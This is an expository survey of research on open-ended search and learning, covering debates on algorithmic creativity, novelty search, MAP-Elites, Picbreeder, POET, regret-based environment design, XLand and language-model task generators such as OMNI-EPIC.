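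Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's inputs determine its outputs, with no contribution from the history of its internal organization. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects that a language model's weights and the text it has just processed are such a history. Two models with different training can respond differently to the same input, so the objection succeeds against the claim as worded, but it doesn't show that either model has goals of its own.

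### What if organisms are computable?

If a computer could imitate a crow to any desired accuracy, the imitation would find the same new uses for sticks as the crow, and an argument that no algorithm can do this would be wrong. Roli and colleagues accept that the argument therefore rules out such an imitation, and conclude that organisms are not Turing machines, the idealized computers that define what is computable.

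Jaeger rejects the view that every physical process is a computation. He says Turing's theory describes what a person does when calculating by rote, and that it is a mistake to read it as a theory of nature. But the objection requires only the weaker assumption that a program can simulate an organism closely enough, whether or not the organism computes anything.

Against this weaker assumption, the defenders cite the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that a self-maintaining system "has no largest model". Roli and colleagues explain that any formal model will miss some behaviour, that someone can always extend the model to include it, and that this process never ends. They acknowledge that other researchers have modelled Rosen's own diagram of a living system on a computer. The lack of a final model also does not show that a program couldn't make the extensions itself.

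The physicist David Deutsch draws the opposite conclusion. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argues that the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to simulate any physical object as closely as desired, including a brain. Since human brains create new explanations, he concludes that some program can too. He agrees with Jaeger that more computing power alone will not be enough, but he thinks the missing piece is a philosophical theory of how people create explanations, without which programmers don't know what to write.

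Deutsch's argument depends on his claim about physics, and it shows at most that a suitable program exists, not how to find one. People may not need to understand creativity before they can build it, because evolution produced creative brains without understanding anything. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar distinction between existence and construction when he discusses another impossibility argument. He says it shows only that the task is impractical with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible.

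### New concepts and reusable parts

Some researchers accept part of the criticism and try to use it to design systems. In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue that a system with fixed purposes eventually exhausts what it can learn, so it must extend its own concepts when it meets a question it cannot decide. The new framework has to preserve the reasoning that worked in the old one and settle at least one question the old one could not.

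Geometry gives a familiar example of adding an axiom. Euclid's other axioms neither prove nor refute the statement that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it. Adding the statement gives ordinary geometry, and adding its denial gives hyperbolic geometry. A program can easily add an axiom, but choosing one worth having is hard. Hegelich and colleagues say that several extensions may qualify and that some will fail or introduce contradictions.

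They also derive a limit from Kolmogorov complexity, similar to the bound showing that a long run adds little to a closed system. They think the limit applies to physical systems in general, which would include brains, so it gives organisms no advantage over computers. Connecting a finite number of agents doesn't remove the limit either. They propose giving the agents a lasting external memory, which could help them keep and combine what they find. But if only the agents write to it, the memory is part of the same closed system and can't remove the limit by itself.

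*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) treats recombination as the source of open-endedness, whereas Roli and colleagues treat it as a limitation. In this framework, a system has a small set P of reusable parts, such as comparing two things or measuring a distance, and a set C of ways to combine them. The closure, written L(P, C), is everything the system can build from these. Even a small P gives a large closure. Ten operations make 100,000 sequences of length five and 10 billion of length ten. Learning new parts is supposed to widen the closure further.

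If a new part is only a name for a combination of old ones, the closure stays the same but the search gets much easier. Suppose a system has ten operations, and a solution takes 20 steps and contains the same five-step sequence three times. There are 10²⁰ sequences of that length. If the system stores the repeated sequence as an eleventh operation, the solution takes eight steps, and there are only 11⁸, or about 200 million, sequences to consider. DreamCoder builds its library in roughly this way. Momennejad and Raileanu propose training neural networks to predict which reusable operation comes next, so that such parts form during learning. Experiments are needed to find out whether this would keep producing useful parts.

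### Definitions and evidence

Part of the disagreement is about the word "space". The space of everything a general-purpose language can express is fixed, but the space of what a system can find with its current concepts and resources grows whenever the system learns a useful concept. Similarly, "algorithm" may refer to the code alone, which usually stays the same, or to a running system with its memory and its connections to the world, which usually changes. No experiment can decide between these usages. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, maintain that current AI systems are unpredictable but never change the space of possibilities. Whether they are right about the space depends partly on which meaning they intend.

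Other points are empirical. Researchers may find a process in living cells that no computer can simulate closely enough, although nobody has yet identified one. They can also give a robot unfamiliar objects and no list of uses, and record how many improvised steps it can combine. The 2022 paper also claims that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. Momennejad and Raileanu say that FunSearch, which uses a language model to write and improve programs, has discovered new mathematical truths. If it has, either some discoveries don't need that kind of insight or a program can have it.

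Such tests can't easily refute Roli and colleagues' claim. They say that an algorithm can find only what was "at least implicitly" in its starting assumptions, so after any success a defender of the claim can say that the discovery was implicit all along. They also take seriously the objection that observers may be unable to tell a sophisticated imitation from a true agent, and reply that their account of agency explains more about living things. To make their claim about algorithms testable, they would have to say before an experiment which uses of the engine block the robot's program already contains.

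## Can a search without a goal keep finding interesting things?

Roli and colleagues pointed out that a robot that has to learn to open coconuts may need to make several discoveries before any of them helps. A search that keeps only the candidates closest to success will discard those discoveries. One response is to reward anything new instead of progress towards a goal.

### When an objective points the wrong way

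Lehman and Stanley call this problem deception in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). An objective is deceptive if a search that follows it is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. For example, someone caught in a finger trap, a woven tube that grips the fingers, will naturally try to pull them apart. To get free, they have to push their fingers together first, which looks like a step backwards.

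Their main experiment uses a simulated robot in a maze. A neural network steers the robot, using six sensors that measure the distance to the walls and four that show roughly where the goal is. The robot succeeds if it is within five units of the goal when its time runs out. The search is for a network that can steer through the maze, not for a route on a map.

The obvious objective is b − d, where d is the robot's final distance from the goal and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. In an empty room, raising this score leads straight to the goal. The harder of the two mazes has dead ends close to the goal, and the real route passes through places further away. Suppose b is 300. A robot stuck in a dead end 40 units from the goal scores 260, while a robot partway along the real route, 150 units from the goal, scores only 150. Evolution then breeds from the robot in the dead end and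 discards the one on the real route.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the distance to the goal. The programmer first chooses a behaviour description, a set of numbers that summarizes what a candidate did. In the maze, it is the robot's final position. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

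Here μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of x among the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones. If k is 3 and the neighbours are 2, 3 and 7 units away, the novelty is 4. A robot in a crowded corner, with neighbours 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 units away, scores only 0.2. (In the maze experiment, the distances are squared.) The search repeats four steps:

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour.
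2. Calculate its novelty.
3. Add it to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Breed new candidates from the most novel ones, with random changes.

The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already visited. The program still checks whether a robot has reached the goal, but only so that it can stop when one has.

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a search guided by distance to the goal and one that chose parents at random. All three used NEAT, a method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds units and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first. Under novelty search, once robots have stopped everywhere that is easy to reach, a robot has to get around a wall to count as new. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

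| Maze | Novelty | Distance to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, against 56,000 for goal-directed search. In the hard maze, goal-directed search did no better than choosing parents at random. But novelty search also failed nearly every time once the robot could leave the maze, because the walls no longer stopped it from producing new behavior simply by wandering off in slightly different directions.

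Novelty search also did better than rewarding distance at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. Its robots covered 4.04 metres in 15 seconds on average, and the best covered 13.7. Robots rewarded for distance averaged 2.88 metres, and the best covered 6.8. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall a long way forward, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards different ways of falling until the robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

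### MAP-Elites

Novelty search doesn't reward improvements to a behaviour it has already found. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in detail MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for many different kinds of solution and a good example of each. Researchers call this approach quality diversity.

The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features that should vary. For a robot, performance could be speed, and the features could be height and weight. Dividing height and weight into ten ranges each gives a map of 100 cells, and each cell holds the fastest robot found so far with that height and weight. The algorithm works as follows:

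1. Generate some random designs, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep the fastest.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a randomly changed copy of its robot.
3. Measure the copy's speed, height and weight.
4. Put the copy in its cell if the cell is empty or the copy is faster than the robot there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2.

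Suppose a tall, heavy robot moves at 2 metres a second, and a changed copy is short and light and moves at only 0.5. An ordinary search for speed would probably discard the copy, but MAP-Elites keeps it unless it already has a faster robot of that size. An earlier method, novelty search with local competition, also compares candidates mainly with similar ones. Lehman and Stanley designed it this way because a single contest in speed would make bacteria compete with bears.

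Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". The features were a network's connection cost and how far it was divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more of the map, and with better networks, than ordinary evolution, novelty search with local competition or random sampling. It also found the best single network. The paper is a draft with preliminary data, but the margins were large.

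The networks' ancestry suggests why this works. Most of the best networks had parents in nearby cells. But Mouret and Clune traced four lineages back to their beginnings and found that lineages often took long paths through different parts of the map, with networks that were good in one region serving as stepping stones to another.

### Who chooses the map, and what happens when it is full?

In both methods, a person decides which differences count. *Agent Spaces* (2021) criticizes novelty search for this, arguing that what it explores depends on the practitioner's beliefs. Even in the maze, recording each robot's final position builds in the knowledge that location matters. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because robots on opposite sides of the goal but equally far from it counted as the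 same.

The description doesn't have to be short or precise. Recording 200 positions instead of one made no significant difference, and dividing the maze into only 16 squares made the search about three times slower. But *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) notes that novelty search can do badly when the space of behaviours is vast or includes features unrelated to the task, and it adds an objective to deal with this. Researchers still combine novelty with an objective. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) covers both pure novelty search and a version that maximizes a weighted sum of novelty and performance.

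A bounded map also fills up. Mouret and Clune write that MAP-Elites expands into new niches "until there are none left". Their retina map had 512 × 512 cells, or 262,144. Once a search has filled every cell it can reach, it can only improve on the networks already there. A finer grid postpones this point but adds no new kinds of network.

The maze has infinitely many possible final positions, so novelty search never runs out of them. But after it has explored the maze, it can only find robots that stop in slightly different places, which Lehman and Stanley admit is underwhelming to a human observer. According to *Particle Swarm Optimization based on Novelty Search* (2022), novelty search in the long run resembles picking behaviours uniformly at random from the behaviour space. That is still much better than picking networks at random, since most random networks do roughly the same few things.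 But it means the search spreads evenly over a space somebody has defined, without extending it.

### What people found on Picbreeder

A search may not need a behaviour description if people choose what to keep. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) added human selection to novelty search in the maze. Picbreeder, which Stanley and his students opened to the public in 2007, used human selection alone.

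Each Picbreeder image comes from a small neural network. It takes the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and returns the brightness of that point. Because the network combines functions such as sine waves and bell curves, the images tend to have symmetries and repeated patterns. A user sees 15 images and selects the ones they like. The site then shows 15 new images, which NEAT makes by changing or combining the networks behind the chosen images. Once satisfied with an image, the user publishes it, and anyone else can start from it, which the site calls branching.

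Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report that users of Picbreeder had published over 7,500 images by August 2010, 88% of which were branches of other images. A session averaged about 20 generations, but a published image had about 151 generations of ancestors, so no single user had to go through them all. The images included faces, animals, landscapes and planets.

The lineages are the best-known evidence for stepping stones. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) describe the ancestors of an image called the Skull, which took 74 generations to evolve. The ancestors resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and nobody would guess from them that a skull would follow. An image of a car on the site descended from an image of a face, with an eye and a frog in between.

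An image's rating only partly predicted whether its descendants would be rated highly. Top-rated images had four times as many top-rated children as the average image, but most top-rated images did not have top-rated parents. If the site had deleted every unpopular image, it would have lost many of its best results.

Picbreeder is also weaker evidence of endless exploration than its reputation suggests. Secretan and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.088) between an image's rating and the number of generations behind it, so images with longer lineages were not reliably rated higher. One user published over 2,500 images, and the ten most active users published over half of the top-rated ones. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that the site had almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users by 2014. It closed around 2016, so nobody knows whether its users would have run out of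 new things to find.

### Replacing the people with models

For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Sam Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder to find out what made it work. They replaced its users with vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. In each session, a model either branches from a sample of 100 published images or starts from random networks. It then selects parents for 20 generations and publishes one image. Separate copies of the model rate the archive. The team ran each experiment for 2,000 sessions and repeated it with six random seeds.

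The experiment has a partial goal even without a target image, because the instructions tell the model to evolve images that resemble familiar objects. The models also needed more constraints than people. When Earle and colleagues let the models decide when to publish, the models published almost at once and ended the session.

Three scores compare the archives:

- **Semantic recall** takes 1,824 names of things, finds the image that best matches each name, and measures how good these matches are overall.
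- **Visual coverage** measures how widely the images are spread. It picks 100 images that are far apart and finds the smallest distance within which every other image is close to one of them.
- **Semantic coverage** does the same with one-sentence captions that a model writes for the images.

| Who chose the images | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
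| Model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

Even random choices get 90% of the human score for recall, so the other scores should be compared with the bottom row. Compared with random choices, the default model was good at producing recognizable things, but its images were hardly more varied. With 1,000 personalities, the model came close to people on two scores and slightly exceeded them on the third.

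Yet Earle and colleagues thought the human archive was clearly more diverse and evocative. The default archives contained dozens of minor variations on the same forms, such as foxes and fishbones. This repetition barely affects the scores. Recall uses only the best match for each name, so a hundred nearly identical foxes don't directly lower it. Coverage depends on how far apart the images are, not on how many there are of each kind.

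Coverage can also reward noise. With 1,000 personalities, 10–20% of the archive consisted of fine, mostly grey patterns that nobody could identify. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial images, in which a neural network recognizes things that people can't see. Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the images and wrote the captions. If it gives different patterns of noise captions with different meanings, they will count as semantic variety.

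Earle and colleagues then varied three things that might give people an advantage:

People sometimes choose on a whim, which random selections can mimic. Replacing a quarter of the model's selections with random ones raised visual coverage to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717 without reducing recall, though the images were less sharp. When all selections within a session were random, recall fell to 0.082.

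**Memory.** With no memory of earlier steps, the model kept publishing duplicates, and recall was 0.082. Remembering one step raised recall to 0.087, but remembering two lowered it to 0.083, and remembering ten lowered it to 0.079, about the same as random choices. Several of the ten-step archives were full of almost photographic images of drinks cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suggest that long histories overload the model, and that rereading its own reasons makes it more likely to stick to its first idea, but they tested neither explanation. Coverage recovered when the model remembered the whole session, but it was also told to explain how its image differed from earlier ones, which may account for the improvement.

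A short text gave each session a personality, which was a taste or habit such as a love of fractals. Ten personalities didn't help much, because each kept returning to the same kind of image in the archive. One looking for the red of terracotta published a long series of nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, a session was unlikely to find its own kind of image in the sample, so it probably had to build on something that didn't suit its taste.

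Earle and colleagues ran their main experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro and also tried Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and often got stuck on mushroom shapes, while both Qwen models produced only noise. Newer models have since been released and may behave differently.

### Can great results be planned?

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) generalized these observations into the hypothesis that most ambitious objectives do not "illuminate a path to themselves". Their later book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, applied the hypothesis to society, including education and science funding. In an interview for SuperDataScience's *Open-Ended A.I* (2022), Stanley gives the example of somebody who tries to reach the moon by climbing a mountain. They gain altitude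 all the way to the top but get no closer to having a rocket.

The claim is less sweeping than the book's title, since Stanley accepts that objectives work for modest goals. He recommends following what seems interesting, a judgment that draws on a lifetime of experience, rather than acting at random. The drawback is that nobody can say in advance what they will find.

The moon landings are an obvious counterexample, since they were ambitious and people planned them. In *Review Essay*, the blogger kingcnut defends the book by arguing that modest objectives do work, and that a goal isn't ambitious if one can see the path to it. This makes the claim harder to refute but less informative, because any goal that people reach by planning then counts as modest.

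Woolley and Stanley's experiment is a better test because it fixes the goals in advance. They took six images that people had evolved on Picbreeder and used the same algorithm to try to evolve each one again, with similarity to the original as the objective. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. Fourteen runs matched the simplest image, 11 matched a crescent and one matched an eye. No run matched any of the three most complex images, which included the Skull. The successful runs produced networks with two to four times as much structure as the originals.

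The experiment's measure of similarity may have been poor, but Woolley and Stanley argue that a better one would make the results worse. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so they would score even lower on an accurate measure.

A more serious problem is that the comparison favours Picbreeder. The Skull's lineage covers only 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images, against 4.5 million in each of the failed runs. But the Skull became a target only after somebody had found it. By about 2010, all the site's users together had gone through some 140,000 generations, or roughly 2 million images, and the experiment could have used any striking result among them as its target. Woolley and Stanley say that evolving the Skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. Their experiment shows that a search aimed directly at a goal can fail to reach it, but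 not that a search without a goal would reach it.

The choice of algorithm matters too. Later researchers got closer to Picbreeder's images by adding quality diversity to the search. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, also works well if the structure of the network is fixed beforehand. So a search can reach these particular images by aiming for them. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the resulting networks are badly organized. In the Skull that people evolved, changing a single connection can open the mouth or make an eye wink, whereas in the version trained by gradient descent, such changes tend to wreck the image. A skull evolved by the vision-language models falls in between, since it changes smoothly but lacks such controls. But the methods differ in more than whether they had a goal, so the lack of one may not explain why the human version is better organized.

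MAP-Elites suggests that the objective isn't always the problem. It scores performance as ordinary evolution does, but each network competes only with the one in its own cell. In the retina test, this was enough to find better networks than a search that ranked them all together.

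## Can a system keep inventing new tasks for itself?

Novelty search and MAP-Elites eventually exhaust the problem they are given, and a learner with a fixed set of tasks stalls for a related reason. Reinforcement learning improves an agent by comparing attempts that went well with attempts that went badly. If the reward depends only on success, and the agent succeeds on every attempt at a task or fails on every attempt, there is nothing to compare. Training stops helping once this is true of every task in the set.

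An obvious remedy is to let the system make its own tasks. New tasks are easy to produce, but most of them are trivial, impossible or pointless, so the system also needs a way to choose among them.

### How POET works

POET, a system from Uber AI Labs, invents obstacle courses while training agents to cross them. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) use a small neural network to control a simulated walker with two legs and four motors. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

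A few numbers describe each course: the heights of its stumps and steps, the number of steps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of the ground. POET begins with a flat course and an untrained agent, and then repeats four operations:

1. Mutation. When an agent scores at least 200 on its course, POET may copy the course and randomly change some of the numbers, for example by making the widest gap 0.4 units wider.
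2. Filtering. POET keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard, which means that the agent it starts with scores between 50 and 300 on it. Among the courses that pass, POET favours the most novel. When there is no more room, the oldest course leaves the active population.
3. Training. Each agent practises on its own course.
4. Transfer. From time to time, POET tries agents on one another's courses, both as they are and after one step of training. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

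Transfer lets the skills an agent learned on one course serve as a starting point on another. An agent that has settled into a poor way of walking may never improve on its own course, but another agent may have learned a better gait on a different one.

Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new agents on each from scratch with the same learning algorithm. The best scores from five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 required to count as solved. The agents typically walked up to a difficult obstacle and stopped, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

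### Counting new tasks that agents later solve

POET describes each landscape with a few numbers, which allow only a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaces these numbers with a neural network that generates the outline of the ground, using the same kind of network that produces Picbreeder's images. The network can grow during a run, and in theory it can describe any landscape.

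Without a list of obstacles, the system needed another way to tell whether a course was new. Enhanced POET ranks the agents by how well they do on each course and compares the rankings. An agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last, but it may come first on a course with high stumps. A course that changes the ranking probably poses a new kind of challenge, whatever it looks like.

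The team also introduced a measure of progress called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far, including retired ones, and if some agent later solves it. If a run creates 100 courses, of which 40 fail the first test and another 25 remain unsolved, the count is 35.

The two versions ran for 60,000 iterations and began at a similar pace. The original's curve flattened after about 20,000 iterations, when that version was running out of new obstacles. The enhanced version's curve rose almost in a straight line to the end, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra training that harder courses require. They expect this curve to flatten eventually too, because a walker can cross only a limited range of landscapes.

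A rising count is good evidence that the system keeps finding courses its earlier agents could not easily handle, but not that the courses differ in any deeper way. All of them consist of ground to cross from left to right.

Wang and colleagues also selected 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs, and tried to solve them without POET. They trained agents directly with two algorithms, and also with a handmade curriculum that raised the ground from flat to its full height in 50 steps. These methods solved some early courses but did far worse on the later ones. As in Woolley and Stanley's Picbreeder experiment, the choice of targets favours the open-ended system, because POET had already solved every course.

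Another possible limit is the size of the agent's network. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (Nasir, Beukman and colleagues, 2022) compared Enhanced POET's fixed networks with networks that could grow. The count for the fixed networks slowed after about 13,000 iterations, while the best growing version kept a steady pace. Nasir and colleagues conclude that fixed networks eventually lack the capacity for harder courses. But their best growing networks generally had fewer units than the fixed ones, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The growing version also used a different training method and tested more candidates, and each version was run only twice.

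### Regret as a guide to difficulty

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points suit one walking simulator, and someone has to choose new limits for every other domain. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposes using regret instead. An agent's regret on a task is the best achievable score minus its own score. The best achievable score is usually unknown, so the paper's method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent.

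PAIRED trains three networks together. A generator designs tasks, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The generator's reward is the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the protagonist's average. The hypothetical scores below show how this works for three mazes.

| Maze | Antagonist's best score | Protagonist's average | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
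| Open room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Long detour | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator rewarded only for making the protagonist fail would wall off the goal every time. PAIRED's generator gets no reward for that, so it builds the detour. If practice then raises the protagonist's average there to 7, the regret falls to 1 and the generator has to find another weakness. When both agents do equally badly in a solvable maze, the estimated regret is wrongly zero, so the generator again gets no reward.

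Later methods mostly dropped the learned generator. Prioritized level replay, or PLR, creates random tasks, estimates the agent's regret on each and replays those with high estimates. ACCEL also makes small changes to those tasks, much as POET does. The 2023 paper *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* reported fixes that let PAIRED match such methods in mazes, car racing and two-legged walking.

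Choosing tasks by regret can fail even when regret is measured exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes "regret stagnation", in which learning stops early although other tasks could still teach the agent something. Suppose an agent has one chance to choose between two identical doors, with a reward of 1 behind one of them. It can only guess, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it practises. In a separate maze, its regret is 0.3, and practice could reduce this to zero. A generator that always seeks the highest regret keeps choosing the doors, so the agent doesn't get to practise in the maze.

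The other agents in a task can also cause problems. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to generate teammates for an agent that has to cooperate with unfamiliar agents. Regret alone rewards teammates that sabotage the task, such as one that works well with its preferred partner but ruins the task for everyone else. ROTATE therefore also rewards teammates for remaining competent in the situations that arise during training. In competitive games, the MAESTRO method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) keeps a separate collection of high-regret environments for each opponent, because an environment that is hard against one opponent may be easy against another.

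### Do chosen tasks beat random ones?

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether the usual estimates of regret pick out useful tasks. In a simulated navigation problem, they sorted 2,500 levels by how often a trained robot succeeded. Of two common estimates, one did not correlate with how much the robot could still learn from a level, and the other correlated only weakly. Both often gave high scores to levels that the robot had already mastered. With several robots at once, the existing methods did no better than choosing levels at random.

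Their replacement is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves nine times out of ten scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores zero. Their method regularly tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps the most learnable ones, and mixes them with new random levels for training. It beat the existing methods in all four of their test domains. A version that used exact regret also did well in single-robot navigation, but only when it could choose from levels already known to be solvable. The problem with regret therefore seems to lie more in the poor estimates of it than in the idea of using it to choose levels.

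Learnability doesn't settle the matter either. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs for each combination. The table shows success rates for two of the robots. "Random" means random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and "unfamiliar" means structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no method trained on.

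| Training tasks | Go1, random | Go1, unfamiliar | Barkour, random | Barkour, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |
| Random, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Replay by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| Random, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Step-by-step promotion | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |

On random terrain, easy random tasks beat both PAIRED and learnability by a wide margin, partly because the test terrain was fairly easy too. On unfamiliar terrain, learnability beat easy random tasks, though only slightly on Go1. The simple promotion rule, which makes the terrain harder when at least half of a group's attempts succeed and easier when the robots barely move, was the most reliable method. It was among the best in 13 of 20 comparisons, against 11 for ACCEL and none for random tasks from the full range.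 Even with the 2023 fixes, PAIRED was among the best methods on only two of the five robots, and on one of those its results varied enormously between runs.

No method was best everywhere, so choosing tasks by regret or learnability is not a general solution. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) still uses ACCEL as a main baseline because of its strong record. But all these methods choose from a space of tasks that somebody has already defined. In the robot benchmark, for example, eight numbers describe every terrain.

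### XLand and its 25 billion tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's attempt at a much larger space of tasks. Its three-dimensional world, XLand, generates landscapes, objects and games automatically. Goals combine simple relations such as being near, holding or seeing something. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen. A more complicated goal might be to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one, or to stand near the yellow one while watching an opponent.

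Most random combinations are useless for training, so XLand tests each proposed task by running it ten times with the agent and ten times with random actions. It accepts the task if random actions do badly, the agent reliably does better than them, and the agent has not already mastered the task. For example, if the maximum score is 900 points, the rule might require random actions to average below 5, and the agent to beat them by at least 2 points every time but never score above 450. XLand trains several agents at once and also adjusts these thresholds, copying the settings of agents that do better.

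Agents trained on about 700,000 games could score on every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that they had never played. They often experimented with objects until something earned a reward.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes a successor, AdA, that had to learn new rules during a task. In its environment, XLand 2.0, objects can react with one another. When a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. Such rules may be hidden from the agent, so it has to discover them by experiment. It gets several trials at the same task and remembers the earlier ones, but its network's parameters don't change between trials.

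The team combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to make a pool of 25 billion tasks. AdA trained on tasks from this pool that had high estimated regret. Choosing tasks this way, or with a filter like XLand's, worked much better than picking them uniformly at random. This contrasts with the mixed results for robots, perhaps because so many random XLand tasks are far too hard or too easy.

After training, AdA improved with extra trials on more than 80% of new test tasks. On 30 handmade tasks, it adapted about as quickly as human players, although the players reported a lag in the controls. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely happens in XLand.

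AdA's performance plateaued after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to limits in the richness of the tasks and the size of the network. The AdA experiments are consistent with both explanations. Increasing the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion raised test scores, and the larger of two networks gained more. Larger networks helped less when the tasks were too simple.

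The number of tasks was probably not the problem. AdA's main single-player training run lasted 100 billion steps, and each trial takes at least 75 steps, so the agent completed at most about 1.3 billion trials and practised on no more than about 5% of the pool. The tasks it never saw used the same shapes, colours and kinds of rule as the ones it did see, so it probably had little new to learn from most of them.

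### Asking a language model what is interesting

Regret and learnability depend on how well an agent performs, not on whether a task is worth learning. An agent that can collect two pieces of wood can usually learn to collect three, then four, and so on without end. In 2023, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced OMNI, which uses a language model to recognize such dull variations. They reason, as do Hughes and colleagues, that language models have learned from human writing what people find interesting.

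OMNI first measures learning progress by looking for tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. The language model is then given a list of the tasks the agent already does well and picks out others that would be interestingly different. Training concentrates on tasks that meet both conditions. One experiment used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with a task list that included many repetitive tasks and many that were far too hard. Agents learned more with OMNI than when tasks were chosen by learning progress alone, which in turn worked better than choosing uniformly at random. The language model therefore helped, but it could choose only from tasks that the game already allowed.

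OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor and colleagues introduced in 2024, has language models write the environments too. One model is given related tasks from an archive of successes and failures and proposes a new one in words. Another turns the proposal into code for a physics simulator, including the scoring. A judge compares the result with similar earlier tasks and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. A reinforcement learning agent then attempts the task, and the outcome goes into the archive, so later proposals can build on a success or be easier after a failure.

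Faldor and colleagues tested one version of the system without the archive and another without the judge. Both produced less varied tasks than the full system, which suggests that each part matters. However, in the longest demonstration, with about 200 tasks, the researchers assumed that agents would succeed instead of training any. This demonstration shows that language models can keep varying tasks for a while, but not that a learner can keep up with them. Because the judge follows human taste, it may also reject a strange task that would have become a useful stepping stone.

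### Training in generated worlds

Code for a physics simulator can create only what the simulator supports. A world model avoids this restriction by learning from recordings how a scene changes when somebody acts in it. It can then generate the next image after each action without handwritten rules for the objects.

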